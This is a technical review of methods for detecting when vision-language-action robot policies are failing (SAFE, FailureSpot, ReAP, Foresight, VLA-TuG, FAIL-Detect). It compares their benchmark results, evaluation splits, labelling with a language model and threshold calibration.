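For each VLA, Gu and colleagues used 50 rollouts of every LIBERO-10 task. They left out three tasks chosen at random, trained the detector on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven, and used the remaining 40% to measure performance on seen tasks. SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot set-ups, provided four tasks for each of two robots, and they left out one task per robot. They repeated each experiment three times with different tasks left out.

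LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts always last longest, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. To prevent this, the team compared all rollouts of a task at the same length.

In the physical tests, a Franka robot arm attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. The team collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, left out three tasks at a time and averaged the results over five such splits.

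The table compares the AUROC (in percent) of SAFE-MLP with that of logpZO, a score from Xu and colleagues that measures how unusual the robot's data are.

| VLA and setting | SAFE-MLP, seen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks | logpZO, seen tasks | logpZO, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 | 61.6 | 52.9 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 | 91.5 | 83.1 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
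| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 74.7 |
| Average in simulation | 81.4 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 71.0 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 86.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 52.2 |

In simulation, SAFE-MLP scored 3.4 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, while logpZO scored 8.7 points lower. SAFE-LSTM did about as well as SAFE-MLP, at 77.0% on unseen tasks. The best of the other methods reached 73.9% by comparing each feature vector with its nearest neighbours among stored successes and failures. SAFE-MLP's lead over logpZO came almost entirely from OpenVLA and SimplerEnv. On unseen tasks, it was slightly behind logpZO when the policy was π0-FAST, and the two were level when it was π0. The SimplerEnv figures varied widely with the choice of unseen task, with standard deviations of about 8 points for SAFE-MLP and 15 for logpZO.

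On the physical robot, a harder test, SAFE-MLP's AUROC fell from 86.8% on seen tasks to 64.2% on unseen ones. No other method did better on the unseen tasks, but 64.2% is too low to rely on the alarm alone.

### Should a new situation count as a failure?

Gu and colleagues trained on failures because they object to detectors that learn only from successes and treat any departure from them as a failure. That may be reasonable for a robot that repeats one job in one place, but a general-purpose robot constantly encounters new objects, instructions and rooms. If each of these triggered an alarm, the robot would keep stopping during tasks it could have finished.

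The experiment doesn't directly test this argument, although the gap between SAFE and logpZO on unseen tasks seems to support it. Xu and colleagues designed logpZO to learn from successes alone, but Gu and colleagues trained one logpZO model on successes and another on failures, and used the difference between their scores. Both methods therefore had the same labels, and the results show only that SAFE used them better on average.

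Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *ReAP* while testing their own detector. They trained two novelty detectors only on successful OpenVLA rollouts from seven LIBERO tasks and tested them on the other three. RND, the better of the two, reached a balanced accuracy of 66.1%. SAFE, which also trains on failures, showed no clear advantage, with 65.3% for SAFE-MLP and 63.2% for SAFE-LSTM.

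However, Liu and colleagues set every detector's threshold using successful rollouts of the new tasks, so scores that were high merely because a task was new also raised the threshold. Novelty is therefore much less of a handicap when a robot has a few successful recordings of its new task, though the objection still applies when it has none.

SAFE has the same problem. Its thresholds came from familiar tasks, and in three of the five combinations of VLA and setting, it raised more false alarms on new tasks than the chosen limit allowed.

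### Marking when a failure begins

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure, even if the robot behaved normally until it dropped a cup near the end. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue in *FailureSpot* that these wrong labels make normal and failing behaviour harder to tell apart. They went through rollouts frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task and when it recovered, if it did. They used a broad criterion, counting a robot as failing when it no longer made meaningful progress.

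Because this work is slow, FailureSpot trains on such marks for only 15% of the rollouts. It first learns from rough labels that a program computes from the VLA's planned actions. The program measures how much each new plan disagrees with the previous one and how large the planned and executed movements are. A higher combined value counts as stronger evidence of failure. People then mark the rollouts that the partly trained detector is least certain about, and training continues on those marks.

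Ma and colleagues trained on three LIBERO tasks and tested on the other seven, a harder split than SAFE's. The table gives AUROC for whole rollouts of the unseen tasks.

| VLA | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | FailureSpot-MLP | FailureSpot-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 67.7 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 78.6 |
| π0-FAST | 69.5 | 73.4 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| OpenVLA | 54.5 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |

FailureSpot was clearly better than SAFE with two of the VLAs and close to chance with OpenVLA. Its AUROC for individual moments was higher, at 90.5% for π0 and 85.8% for π0-FAST with the MLP version, so the marks helped it identify when failures happened. SAFE-MLP's result with OpenVLA dropped from 73.5% in the original experiments to 54.5%, probably partly because there were fewer training tasks, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

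The rough labels also depend on failures people had already noticed. Ma and colleagues describe three such failures: repeating a useless movement, freezing, and moving a lot without making progress. When they trained the MLP version on the rough labels alone, its AUROC on unseen tasks was 73.7% with π0-FAST, 30.4% with π0 and 38.2% with OpenVLA. A value below 50% means the detector tended to score successes as riskier than failures.

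A likely reason is that the signals suit one kind of failure. π0-FAST often fails by swinging its arm widely, and the program counts such large, inconsistent movements as evidence of failure. π0 often repeats a missed grasp and OpenVLA often freezes, so their failures can involve little of this movement. Human marks corrected the problem for π0 but not for OpenVLA. Hand-written signs of failure can therefore mislead a detector when it is used on a policy that fails differently, even if the detector doesn't have to identify the type of failure.

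### Scoring what planned actions will cause

SAFE's score depends on one VLA's internal features, so a different VLA needs a new detector. ReAP and Foresight instead use camera images and planned actions to estimate the results of those actions before the robot carries them out.

Liu and colleagues trained ReAP in two stages. They first trained a network to compute a risk from the current images, using only one outcome label per rollout. For a failed rollout, the target risk rose steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, instead of being 1 at every step. They then trained a second network to predict how the planned actions would change the first network's summary of the images, usually ten steps ahead. The first network's final layer scores both the current and predicted summaries, and the detector raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

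The predictor's accuracy depends on the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another rollout of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%.

With OpenVLA, the complete detector had a balanced accuracy of 77.0% on familiar tasks and 67.7% on the three unseen ones. On the unseen tasks it beat RND by 1.6 points, a margin Liu and colleagues call modest. ReAP's result had a standard deviation of 7 points over three repeats, so the ranking could easily change.

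Liu and colleagues also retrained SAFE-MLP on the rising target for their main comparison, which made it raise alarms earlier but less accurately. Its balanced accuracy on familiar tasks was 68.7%, compared with 79.7% when trained on SAFE's original labels. The original version was also more accurate than ReAP, but it raised its alarm, on average, after 93% of a failed rollout, compared with 64% for the retrained version and 33% for ReAP (a missed failure counts as 100%).

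*Foresight* uses a larger *world model*, a network trained on video to predict how a scene will develop. It keeps the model's image-processing part fixed and trains a new predictor on robot rollouts. At each step, this predictor computes features of the future scene from recent images and the planned actions. Another network, again trained on one outcome label per rollout, processes the sequence of predictions and outputs a failure score. The sequence matters because a block resting on the table is normal before a grasp but a sign of failure after the robot was supposed to lift it.

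*Foresight* has no results for unseen tasks, because the team divided the rollouts at random and every task appeared in training. On LIBERO, its AUROC was 89%, against 91% for SAFE-LSTM. On four much longer household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, its AUROC was 76%, against 72%.

The LIBERO figures should be read with caution because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. π0-FAST succeeded in all 50 attempts to put cream cheese and butter in a basket, but in only one of 50 attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. A detector that ignored the robot's behaviour and scored each rollout by its task's failure rate would have an AUROC of about 86% over all 500 rollouts, according to a calculation from the published success rates. A detector can therefore score well on familiar tasks just by recognising which task the robot is attempting.

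The same trick would give only 50% on the household tasks, which each had equal numbers of successes and failures. Foresight's 76% there is lower than its LIBERO score but is better evidence that the detector responds to what the robot does. SAFE's physical tests had the same even split, so recognising difficult tasks cannot explain its 86.8% on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the detector cannot have learned how often the robot fails at each.

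### A new task is not a new kind of failure

If a detector learns from a robot's failed attempts to grasp a carrot and then flags a failed attempt to grasp a pan lid, it has generalised to a new task but not to a new failure mode. Gu and colleagues show examples of failures that SAFE flagged on unseen simulated tasks, including missed grasps and an imprecise insertion. They call these common failure modes, so the training tasks could well have included them too.

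Testing whether a detector catches unanticipated failures would require a different split of the data. Researchers would sort the failed rollouts by kind, remove every example of one kind from training, such as those where an object slips out of the gripper, and check whether the detector still flagged that kind. The researchers would need to label the kinds of failure to set up the test, but the detector would never receive those labels. None of the four studies did this; SAFE, FailureSpot and ReAP left out tasks, while Foresight left out policies. SAFE's average of 78.0% on unseen tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a failure mode missing from its training data.

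Tests that switch policies come closer to testing detectors on unfamiliar failures, because different policies tend to fail in different ways. *Foresight* reports an AUROC of only 64% for a detector trained on π0-FAST's LIBERO rollouts and tested on OpenVLA's. Balanced accuracy was 90%, and a constant threshold on the peak scores could not produce both figures. The time-varying threshold may have benefited from failed rollouts lasting longer than successful ones. ReAP's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 77.0% to 67.6% when Liu and colleagues trained it on π0 instead. Its balanced accuracy on π0 fell less, from 86.5% to 81.8%, when they trained it on OpenVLA.

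A new policy also moves differently when nothing is wrong, so these drops may have little to do with new failure modes. On a physical robot arm, Foresight reached an AUROC of 94% when trained on a policy called π0.5 and tested on another called ACT, but only 56% when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. The team attributes the difference to how π0.5 recovers from mistakes. When the task is to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, ACT may fail after missing the lion, whereas π0.5 may pick up the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT could mistake this recovery for a failure. *Foresight* concludes that transfer depends on whether the training data cover the new policy's behaviours and failure modes. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that ReAP's transfer may depend on the failure modes in its training data.

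SAFE might still catch some failures that nobody anticipated. If an unfamiliar event makes the VLA freeze or produce erratic actions, its internal features may resemble those of known failures. SAFE is less likely to catch a failure if the VLA carries on as usual while missing its goal. In some of SAFE's simulated rollouts, human annotators recognised the failure only when the robot ran out of time. Gu and colleagues consider such cases hard for detectors too.

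Although SAFE doesn't require naming the kinds of failure, its physical experiments still needed 390 failed rollouts, and someone had to decide in advance what counted as success. If the instruction is to put a carrot in a bowl, a rollout can be labelled a success even though the arm scratched the table on the way. Training on that rollout teaches the detector to give scratching the table a low failure score.

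## VLA-TuG: predicting which of ten failures is coming

SAFE can warn that an attempt is going wrong, but its score doesn't help a robot choose between grasping again, aiming for a different spot and stopping. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a detector that tries to raise the alarm before the failure begins and to name which of ten failures is coming. Like SAFE, it is a small network that uses a VLA's internal features, but it also needs annotated failure modes, which a language model supplies.

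### Ten names and a time

The table lists the ten labels and the percentage of failures with each one, for the simulated benchmark LIBERO-X and for a physical robot.

| Failure mode | What happens | LIBERO-X | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The robot acts on an object or control that the instruction doesn't mention | 37.0 | 1.2 |
| Wrong target | It takes the right object to the wrong destination | 12.3 | 0 |
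| Grasp failure | It never gets a secure hold on the right object | 9.0 | 56.7 |
| Object displacement | It knocks over, pushes away or drops an object | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Placement or insertion failure | The object reaches the right place but ends up in the wrong position | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Open or close failure | It doesn't open or close the right container as required | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Press failure | It uses the right button or knob, without effect | 1.5 | 0 |
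| Stuck or no progress | It loops, hovers, swings back and forth or freezes | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Timeout | It works purposefully but too slowly | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Other | None of the above | 0.4 | 0 |

The released dataset contains 3,180 simulated rollouts of two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. GR00T produced 2,180 of them on LIBERO-X, and each VLA produced 500 on LIBERO-10. Both VLAs rarely failed on the ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks, so the team partly blocked the main camera in half of the LIBERO-10 rollouts. The physical tests added 399 rollouts of a Kinova arm on eight tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a mushroom on a plate, and the arm failed in 254.

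Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the failures from video in three passes. In the first, it viewed the whole rollout and returned a failure mode and a rough time. In the second, it viewed a slowed clip around that time and narrowed the onset to one frame. In the third, it described each three-second stretch in a few words, such as "reaching for mug". Labelling cost about one cent per failed rollout, and less than $50 in total. FailureSpot needed people to mark failure onsets frame by frame.

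Podolinsky and colleagues don't report how well these labels agree with people's, and tests of other Gemini models suggest that the labels may be unreliable. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) showed several models, including Gemini 3.1, videos of a simulated robot picking up objects. The models had to sort the videos into four kinds of failure and success, and they struggled to tell success from failure reliably. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on failures in a simulated chemistry laboratory. It named the right type of failure 39.7% of the time and located the failure correctly 15.5% of the time.

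Gemini 3.5 Flash had one advantage, because it only had to name failures in rollouts that had already failed. But video may not show enough to identify the failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts and found that they performed close to chance when success depended on physical contact. More than half of the Kinova arm's failures were failed grasps, where contact often decides the outcome. People find exact names difficult too. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators labelling computer-generated robot videos agreed more on the broad kind of failure than on its exact type. VLA-TuG's scores for timing and naming therefore measure agreement with Gemini's labels, which may differ from what happened.

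### One network, three outputs

At each step, the VLA plans a short run of actions, which takes 0.4 seconds to carry out on LIBERO-X. VLA-TuG averages the VLA's internal features separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM, the kind of network used in SAFE-LSTM, condenses the lists from all steps so far into 256 numbers, which three small networks take as input.

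The first computes a failure score between 0 and 1. The second uses softmax to give each of the ten failure modes a probability, and these add up to 100%. The third produces 64 numbers, trained to be close to a numerical version of Gemini's phrase for the current action from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common form. The alarm doesn't use this third output, which the team added in the hope that the LSTM would learn a more meaningful summary.

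Training adds the errors of the three outputs with equal weight. The detector trains in about seven seconds on one graphics card and adds 0.12 milliseconds to each step, so its score is ready before the robot carries out the planned actions.

### Learning from the moments before a failure

If a robot drops a cup at step 30 of a 100-step rollout, SAFE trains on all 100 steps as examples of failure, while VLA-TuG trains on only the first 30. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that features recorded after a failure describe only failures already seen, whereas earlier features may contain warning signs common to many failures. They leave out the later steps instead of labelling them as successes because the rollout has visibly failed by then.

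MIND, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, instead trains on frames from the onset of the failure onwards. It leaves out earlier frames because the policy may still be behaving as it would in a successful attempt.

MIND's objection applies to VLA-TuG, which labels even the first step of a failed rollout as a failure. The robot has done nothing wrong by then, so from that step the detector can only learn which situations tend to end in failure. In the LIBERO-10 data, a blocked camera may be one of those situations, because the team included rollouts with blocked cameras to obtain more failures. A warning based on the camera view could be useful, but it would not mean that the system had detected a developing mistake.

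### Scoring only early alarms

Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected early if the alarm comes at or before onset. They vary the alarm threshold, plot the early-detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and measure the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, ignoring higher rates as impractical. They divide the area by 0.4 so that a perfect detector scores 100%.

An uninformative detector scores much lower than the 50% it would get on AUROC. Suppose its score has nothing to do with whether the robot will fail. At a threshold where it flags a share f of successful rollouts, it also flags about a share f of failed ones. At best, all those alarms come before onset, so the early-detection rate is f as well. The area under this line from 0 to 0.4 is a triangle:

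(0.4 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.20, or 20%

If only half of its alarms on failed rollouts came in time, the line would be half as steep and the score would be 10%. An uninformative detector therefore scores about 20% or less. It could score higher if failures tended to begin later than successful rollouts end, because it would then have more time to flag a failure than a success.

### New tasks, new combinations and new skills

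The team selected 218 LIBERO-X tasks and held some out of training in three ways. In the mildest test, they held out 43 individual tasks, although similar ones could remain in training. In the next, they held out 56 tasks that combined familiar features, such as the skill, the kind of object and its position relative to a landmark, in ways not seen in training. In the hardest, they held out every task that used one skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects, and repeated this for each of the eight skills.

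This table gives the early-detection area on seen tasks, in percent.

| Method | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new task | LIBERO-X, new combination | LIBERO-X, new skill | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 75.1 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 67.0 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 75.5 | 74.1 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 44.5 |
| SAFE-MLP | 74.1 | 62.9 | 59.3 | 53.7 | 56.8 | 40.1 |
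| FailureSpot | 61.9 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.4 | – |
| STAC | 33.8 | 24.2 | 21.0 | 25.6 | 24.6 | – |
| ActProbe | 39.3 | 32.4 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 20.3 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 85.7 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 43.0 |
| Euclidean | 73.1 | 56.0 | 70.5 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 45.1 |
| PCA-KMeans | 35.7 | 44.5 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 37.8 | 24.0 |

On unseen tasks, the area was smaller in most cases.

| Method | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new task | LIBERO-X, new combination | LIBERO-X, new skill | Physical robot |
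|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| SAFE-MLP | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| FailureSpot | 36.2 | 44.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 19.6 | – |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 | – |
| ActProbe | 26.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 13.6 | – |
| Mahalanobis | 40.2 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
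| Euclidean | 24.2 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| PCA-KMeans | 12.9 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 20.7 | 19.4 |

STAC compares successive action plans, and ActProbe is a small network that uses signals from the robot's actions. The last three methods measure whether a step's features are closer to those of failed or successful training rollouts. Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much the features normally vary. The team wrote its own versions of the rival methods and had to build FailureSpot from the published description.

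VLA-TuG's area fell from 67.8% on familiar tasks to 39.0% on held-out skills, and SAFE-LSTM's fell from 62.5% to 30.1%. Mahalanobis distance had the highest score on familiar tasks, 71.2%, but fell to 15.9%, below the 20% that an uninformative detector can reach. Its statistics come from the training rollouts, so they probably carry little information about a skill that none of those rollouts includes. Six of the nine methods scored between 13.6% and 21.5% on held-out skills.

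VLA-TuG beat SAFE-LSTM by nearly nine points on new skills, but both methods' scores had standard deviations of seven or eight points across skills. SAFE-MLP was ahead of VLA-TuG on individual new tasks. On the physical robot, neither VLA-TuG nor SAFE-LSTM scored far above 20% on unseen tasks. VLA-TuG led by less than one point, with standard deviations of 12 points for VLA-TuG and 19 for SAFE-LSTM.

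The team also trained the VLA-TuG network with SAFE's labels. Its area on new skills dropped to 21.6%, below SAFE-LSTM's 30.1%. VLA-TuG's advantage on LIBERO-X therefore seems to come more from training on the steps before onset than from the design of its network. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, however, SAFE's labels gave a slightly higher score on unseen tasks (52.0% against 47.9%), though the difference is well within the variation between repeats.

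Naming the failures did not improve detection. When the team removed both the failure-mode output and the phrase output, the area on new skills rose from 39.0% to 43.6%. That difference is too small to show that naming hurts detection, but the team found no consistent benefit from either output. These results suggest that if a detector only has to raise an early alarm, its training data needs labels for when failures began but not for what kind they were.

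Gemini's onset times could still be wrong. To check how much the ranking depended on them, the team moved every onset one and then two seconds later without retraining. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG kept its rank among the methods, but on the physical robot, SAFE-LSTM overtook it after a one-second shift. The test covers only a uniform delay, not labels that are early in some rollouts and late in others.

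Holding out a whole skill comes closer to testing unanticipated failures than SAFE's experiments did. If no training task involves pressing a button, the training data probably contains few or no press failures. But the team chose the splits by skill rather than by failure mode, and failures such as freezing can happen with any skill. The average over all eight doesn't show whether VLA-TuG caught the kinds of failure that were missing from training.

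### How often it picks the right name

VLA-TuG names a failure by averaging each of its ten probabilities over the 2.4 seconds up to its alarm and picking the highest. Podolinsky and colleagues measure how often this choice is right for each failure mode, then average those rates so that common modes don't dominate. Calling every failure of the physical robot a failed grasp would be right 57% of the time but would score only 20% on this measure, because accuracy would be 100% in one of the five categories and 0% in the other four.

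The team merged rare failure modes until each category held at least 5% of the failures, which left five categories instead of ten. LIBERO-X has seven, and applying the same rule to its published shares puts open or close failures, press failures, timeouts and "other" into a single category. The LIBERO-X results therefore don't show whether VLA-TuG can tell a failed button press from a drawer that stayed open.

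| | Top choice, seen | Top choice, unseen | Random choice | In top three, seen | In top three, unseen | Random three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new task | 34.2 | 25.5 | 14.3 | 65.1 | 59.9 | 42.9 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 35.6 | 22.6 | 14.3 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 33.6 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 69.4 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| Physical robot | 54.3 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 88.2 | 70.4 | 60.0 |

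Podolinsky and colleagues report that on the physical robot, VLA-TuG beat a baseline that always guesses the most common failure mode by 171% on seen tasks and 8% on unseen ones. Its accuracy was 54.3% and 21.7% respectively, compared with 20.0% for the baseline. The gain on seen tasks is substantial, but the 1.7-point gain on unseen tasks is probably noise, because accuracy fell to 12.1% when the team had VLA-TuG name each failure at its labelled onset instead of at the first alarm.

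One possible reason is that some types of failure happen mainly in one task. Few of the arm's eight tasks involve opening or closing anything. If most open or close failures happened while the arm was closing the drawer, holding out that task would leave few examples for learning to identify that type of failure.

The paper's largest claimed gain in top-three accuracy on unseen tasks, a relative gain of 44%, comes from the new-skill test. The model scored 56.3%, while always predicting the three most common failure modes in training scored 39.0%. Choosing three modes at random would have scored 42.9%, and the gain over that is 31%. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three predicted modes. That seems reasonable when one of them requires an immediate stop, though it would also make the robot stop more often than necessary.

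### Limiting missed failures as well as false alarms

A conformal threshold set from successful rollouts limits false alarms but not missed failures. VLA-TuG can limit both with a method called Learn-then-Test if the calibration data include failures with known onset times. An engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. A program then tries up to 181 thresholds. For each one, it counts the false alarms and the failures not flagged in time, then calculates how likely each count would be to come out this low if the threshold broke the corresponding limit. It accepts the threshold only if both probabilities are at most 0.25%. This cut-off accounts for the number of thresholds tried and gives 90% confidence that every accepted threshold meets both limits.

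For example, with 80 successful calibration rollouts and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is 20% would produce six or fewer false alarms about 0.18% of the time, and seven or fewer about 0.53% of the time. Learn-then-Test can therefore accept a threshold with six false alarms, but not one with seven. An ordinary conformal threshold would allow 15. If no threshold passes both tests, the method abstains, and the engineer learns before using the robot that the detector cannot support the chosen limits.

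The team tried this in 14 LIBERO-X runs. With limits of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detections, the method found a threshold in seven runs and abstained in the other seven. In the seven runs with a threshold, both limits held on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, which the guarantee doesn't formally cover, the false-alarm limit held in five of those runs and the early-detection limit in four. For false-alarm limits from 15% to 50%, the method abstained in four to seven runs. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the remaining runs and the early-detection limit in 57–90%.

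Those abstention figures depend on how the team chose its targets. For each false-alarm limit, it reported the highest early-detection rate that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs, which capped abstentions at seven. No early-detection target qualified at a false-alarm limit of 10%. The team could not test the method on the physical robot because each run had only 12 to 14 successful calibration rollouts, which was too few.

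An ordinary conformal threshold with a 20% limit stayed within that limit on unseen tasks in only three of 14 runs. Much of the difference comes from Learn-then-Test setting a more conservative threshold. On unseen tasks, Learn-then-Test with a 20% limit gave 15.5% false alarms and 37.0% early detections, while an ordinary conformal threshold with a 10% limit gave 15.6% and 35.3%. The comparison is imperfect because Learn-then-Test's figures leave out the runs in which it abstained. It still suggests that an engineer could get similar alarms by choosing a stricter conformal limit, but would have no assurance about missed failures.

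### How often an alarm is real

Once both rates are known, they can be turned into the chance that an alarm means a real failure. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate:

chance that an alarm is real = (p × D) / [p × D + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its attempts, and the detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 15% of successes. Over 1,000 attempts, it would flag on average 40 of the 50 failures and about 143 of the 950 successes, so only about 22% of its alarms would be real.

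The guaranteed minimum for D and maximum for F give a lower bound on this chance. Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58–71% on LIBERO-X, where the robot failed in 58% of its rollouts. A robot ready for regular use should fail much less often. If the detector is guaranteed to catch at least 35% of failures early, with a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, the bound is 71% on LIBERO-X but only 8% for a robot that fails in one attempt out of 20. Even if the detector caught 80% of that robot's failures, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 4% for half of its alarms to be real.

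Frequent false alarms matter less if the response is harmless. In the team's demonstrations, an alarm pauses the policy and triggers a small correction. The program moves the gripper sideways for a predicted grasp failure in simulation, and towards the destination for a wrong target or a bad placement. For anything else, the VLA plans again from where it is. In one published example, a bowl ends up in the correct half of a drainer after a correction, but the team did not measure how often corrections help or how often they spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. *Body and Soul* (2026), a paper on another system for supervising robot policies, cites Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a VLA's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved its success rate.

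### Cheap labels on a fixed list

Cheap labelling makes a list of failure types much easier to change. At one cent each, relabelling all 1,791 failures in these experiments with different names would cost about $18, and the detector would retrain in seconds. A team can add a new kind of failure as soon as it has recorded enough examples, but people still have to notice the failure and choose its name.

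Other teams have chosen different categories. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) sorts failures into four modes, including one in which the robot's estimate of its progress through the task is wrong. Wang and colleagues include skipped steps, steps in the wrong order and breaches of laboratory protocol, such as hazardous mixtures. *Body and Soul* attributes 19% of its robot's failures to losing track of a task's order or progress. VLA-TuG's list has no specific category for doing the right actions in the wrong order.

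Gemini could have put such cases under "other", but it used that label for only five of the 1,791 failures. The label counts don't show whether the ten modes cover nearly everything that goes wrong in these tabletop tasks or Gemini tends to pick a specific name even when none fits well. Other labelling prompts give the model even less room to express uncertainty. The prompt in *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) tells a model to choose exactly one category from its list, and the prompt in *WorldGuide* (2026) requires a failure time even when the moment is somewhat ambiguous.

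VLA-TuG might still raise an alarm for an unanticipated failure, because its failure score doesn't depend on recognising the mode. But its mode output would divide the probability among the ten labels, and it had at most five examples of "other" to learn from. If a gripper finger jammed, for instance, VLA-TuG might predict a grasp failure, and the correction used in simulation would move the gripper sideways without freeing the finger.

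## FAIL-Detect and FIPER: learning only from successful runs

FAIL-Detect (2025) and FIPER (2025) learn what successful runs look like and flag departures from them, without using a list of failures. They can detect a jammed gripper finger that nobody has named or recorded, but only if the jam makes the robot's images, positions or planned actions unusual.

Successful runs are also easier to collect than failures. People often train a policy by demonstrating a task, and those demonstrations can train the detector too. But the approach assumes that failures look different from successes and that new successes look like old ones, and either assumption can be wrong.

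### FAIL-Detect's two stages

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect for policies that learn by imitation. In the first stage, a network learns from successful demonstrations to turn the robot's current situation into a single score, which should be low when the situation is familiar. In the second stage, the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a time-varying conformal threshold set from successful rollouts.

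The scores use only the two most recent observations, which combine features from the camera images with the state of the arms and grippers. Some scores also use the planned actions. The team compared seven scores of its own with two rival methods. The best two were logpZO, which the team invented, and random network distillation (RND), which it adapted from earlier work.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an observation is

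logpZO uses a *flow model*, a network that learns to move points from one distribution to another. Here it learns to move observations from successful runs towards random noise centred on zero. Each training example takes an observation O, some noise Z and a point on the straight line between them:

O(s) = O + s × (Z − O), with s between 0 and 1

The network f receives O(s) and s and learns to predict the direction Z − O. To score a new observation, the detector takes one full step from it and squares the length of the result:

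score = |O + f(O, 0)|²

Suppose two numbers describe each observation. For the familiar observation (3, 1), the network might output (−2.9, −1.2). The sum is (0.1, −0.2), so the score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For the observation (3, 6), which is unlike anything in its training data, the network might output (−2.5, −2.0). The sum is (0.5, 4.0), so the score is 0.25 + 16 = 16.25.

Xu and colleagues explain that familiar observations end up close to typical noise, while unusual ones end up far from it. The single step allows a simpler explanation. If training pairs observations with noise at random, the start of the line gives no information about Z. The best prediction of Z is then its average, zero, so the network's best output is −O. The score therefore measures how far the output is from cancelling the observation, which the network was trained to do only for familiar observations.

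RND uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but repeatable. The other learns to copy those outputs on data from successful runs:

score = |copy(O, A) − fixed(O, A)|²

A stands for the planned actions. The copy should be accurate on inputs similar to its training data and less accurate elsewhere, so a large difference suggests an unfamiliar situation. Neither score measures whether the robot is achieving its goal.

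### Bumped cameras and changed towels

In simulation, robots put a square nut on a peg, moved a can between bins, passed a hammer from one arm to another and assembled a frame. To create unfamiliar conditions, the team raised a camera 10 cm during the rollout, as if someone had bumped it. One policy's success rate then fell from 98% to 84% on the can task and from 77% to 53% on the frame task.

In the hardware tests, a two-armed robot had to fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table. In some runs a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. Others began with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula that had not appeared in training. In another task, the robot had to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. The team replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one.

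The best score in simulation averaged about 76% balanced accuracy, and the best on hardware averaged about 74%. In published examples, logpZO crossed its threshold as the nut slipped from the gripper, as the hammer fell between the arms and as a fold went wrong. These examples show that a detector can respond to a failure without being trained on labelled examples of it.

### Choosing the winner after the test

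The 76% and 74% combine the results of whichever score did best in each setting, so they don't describe any single detector. Anyone using a robot has to pick a score before knowing which will do best.

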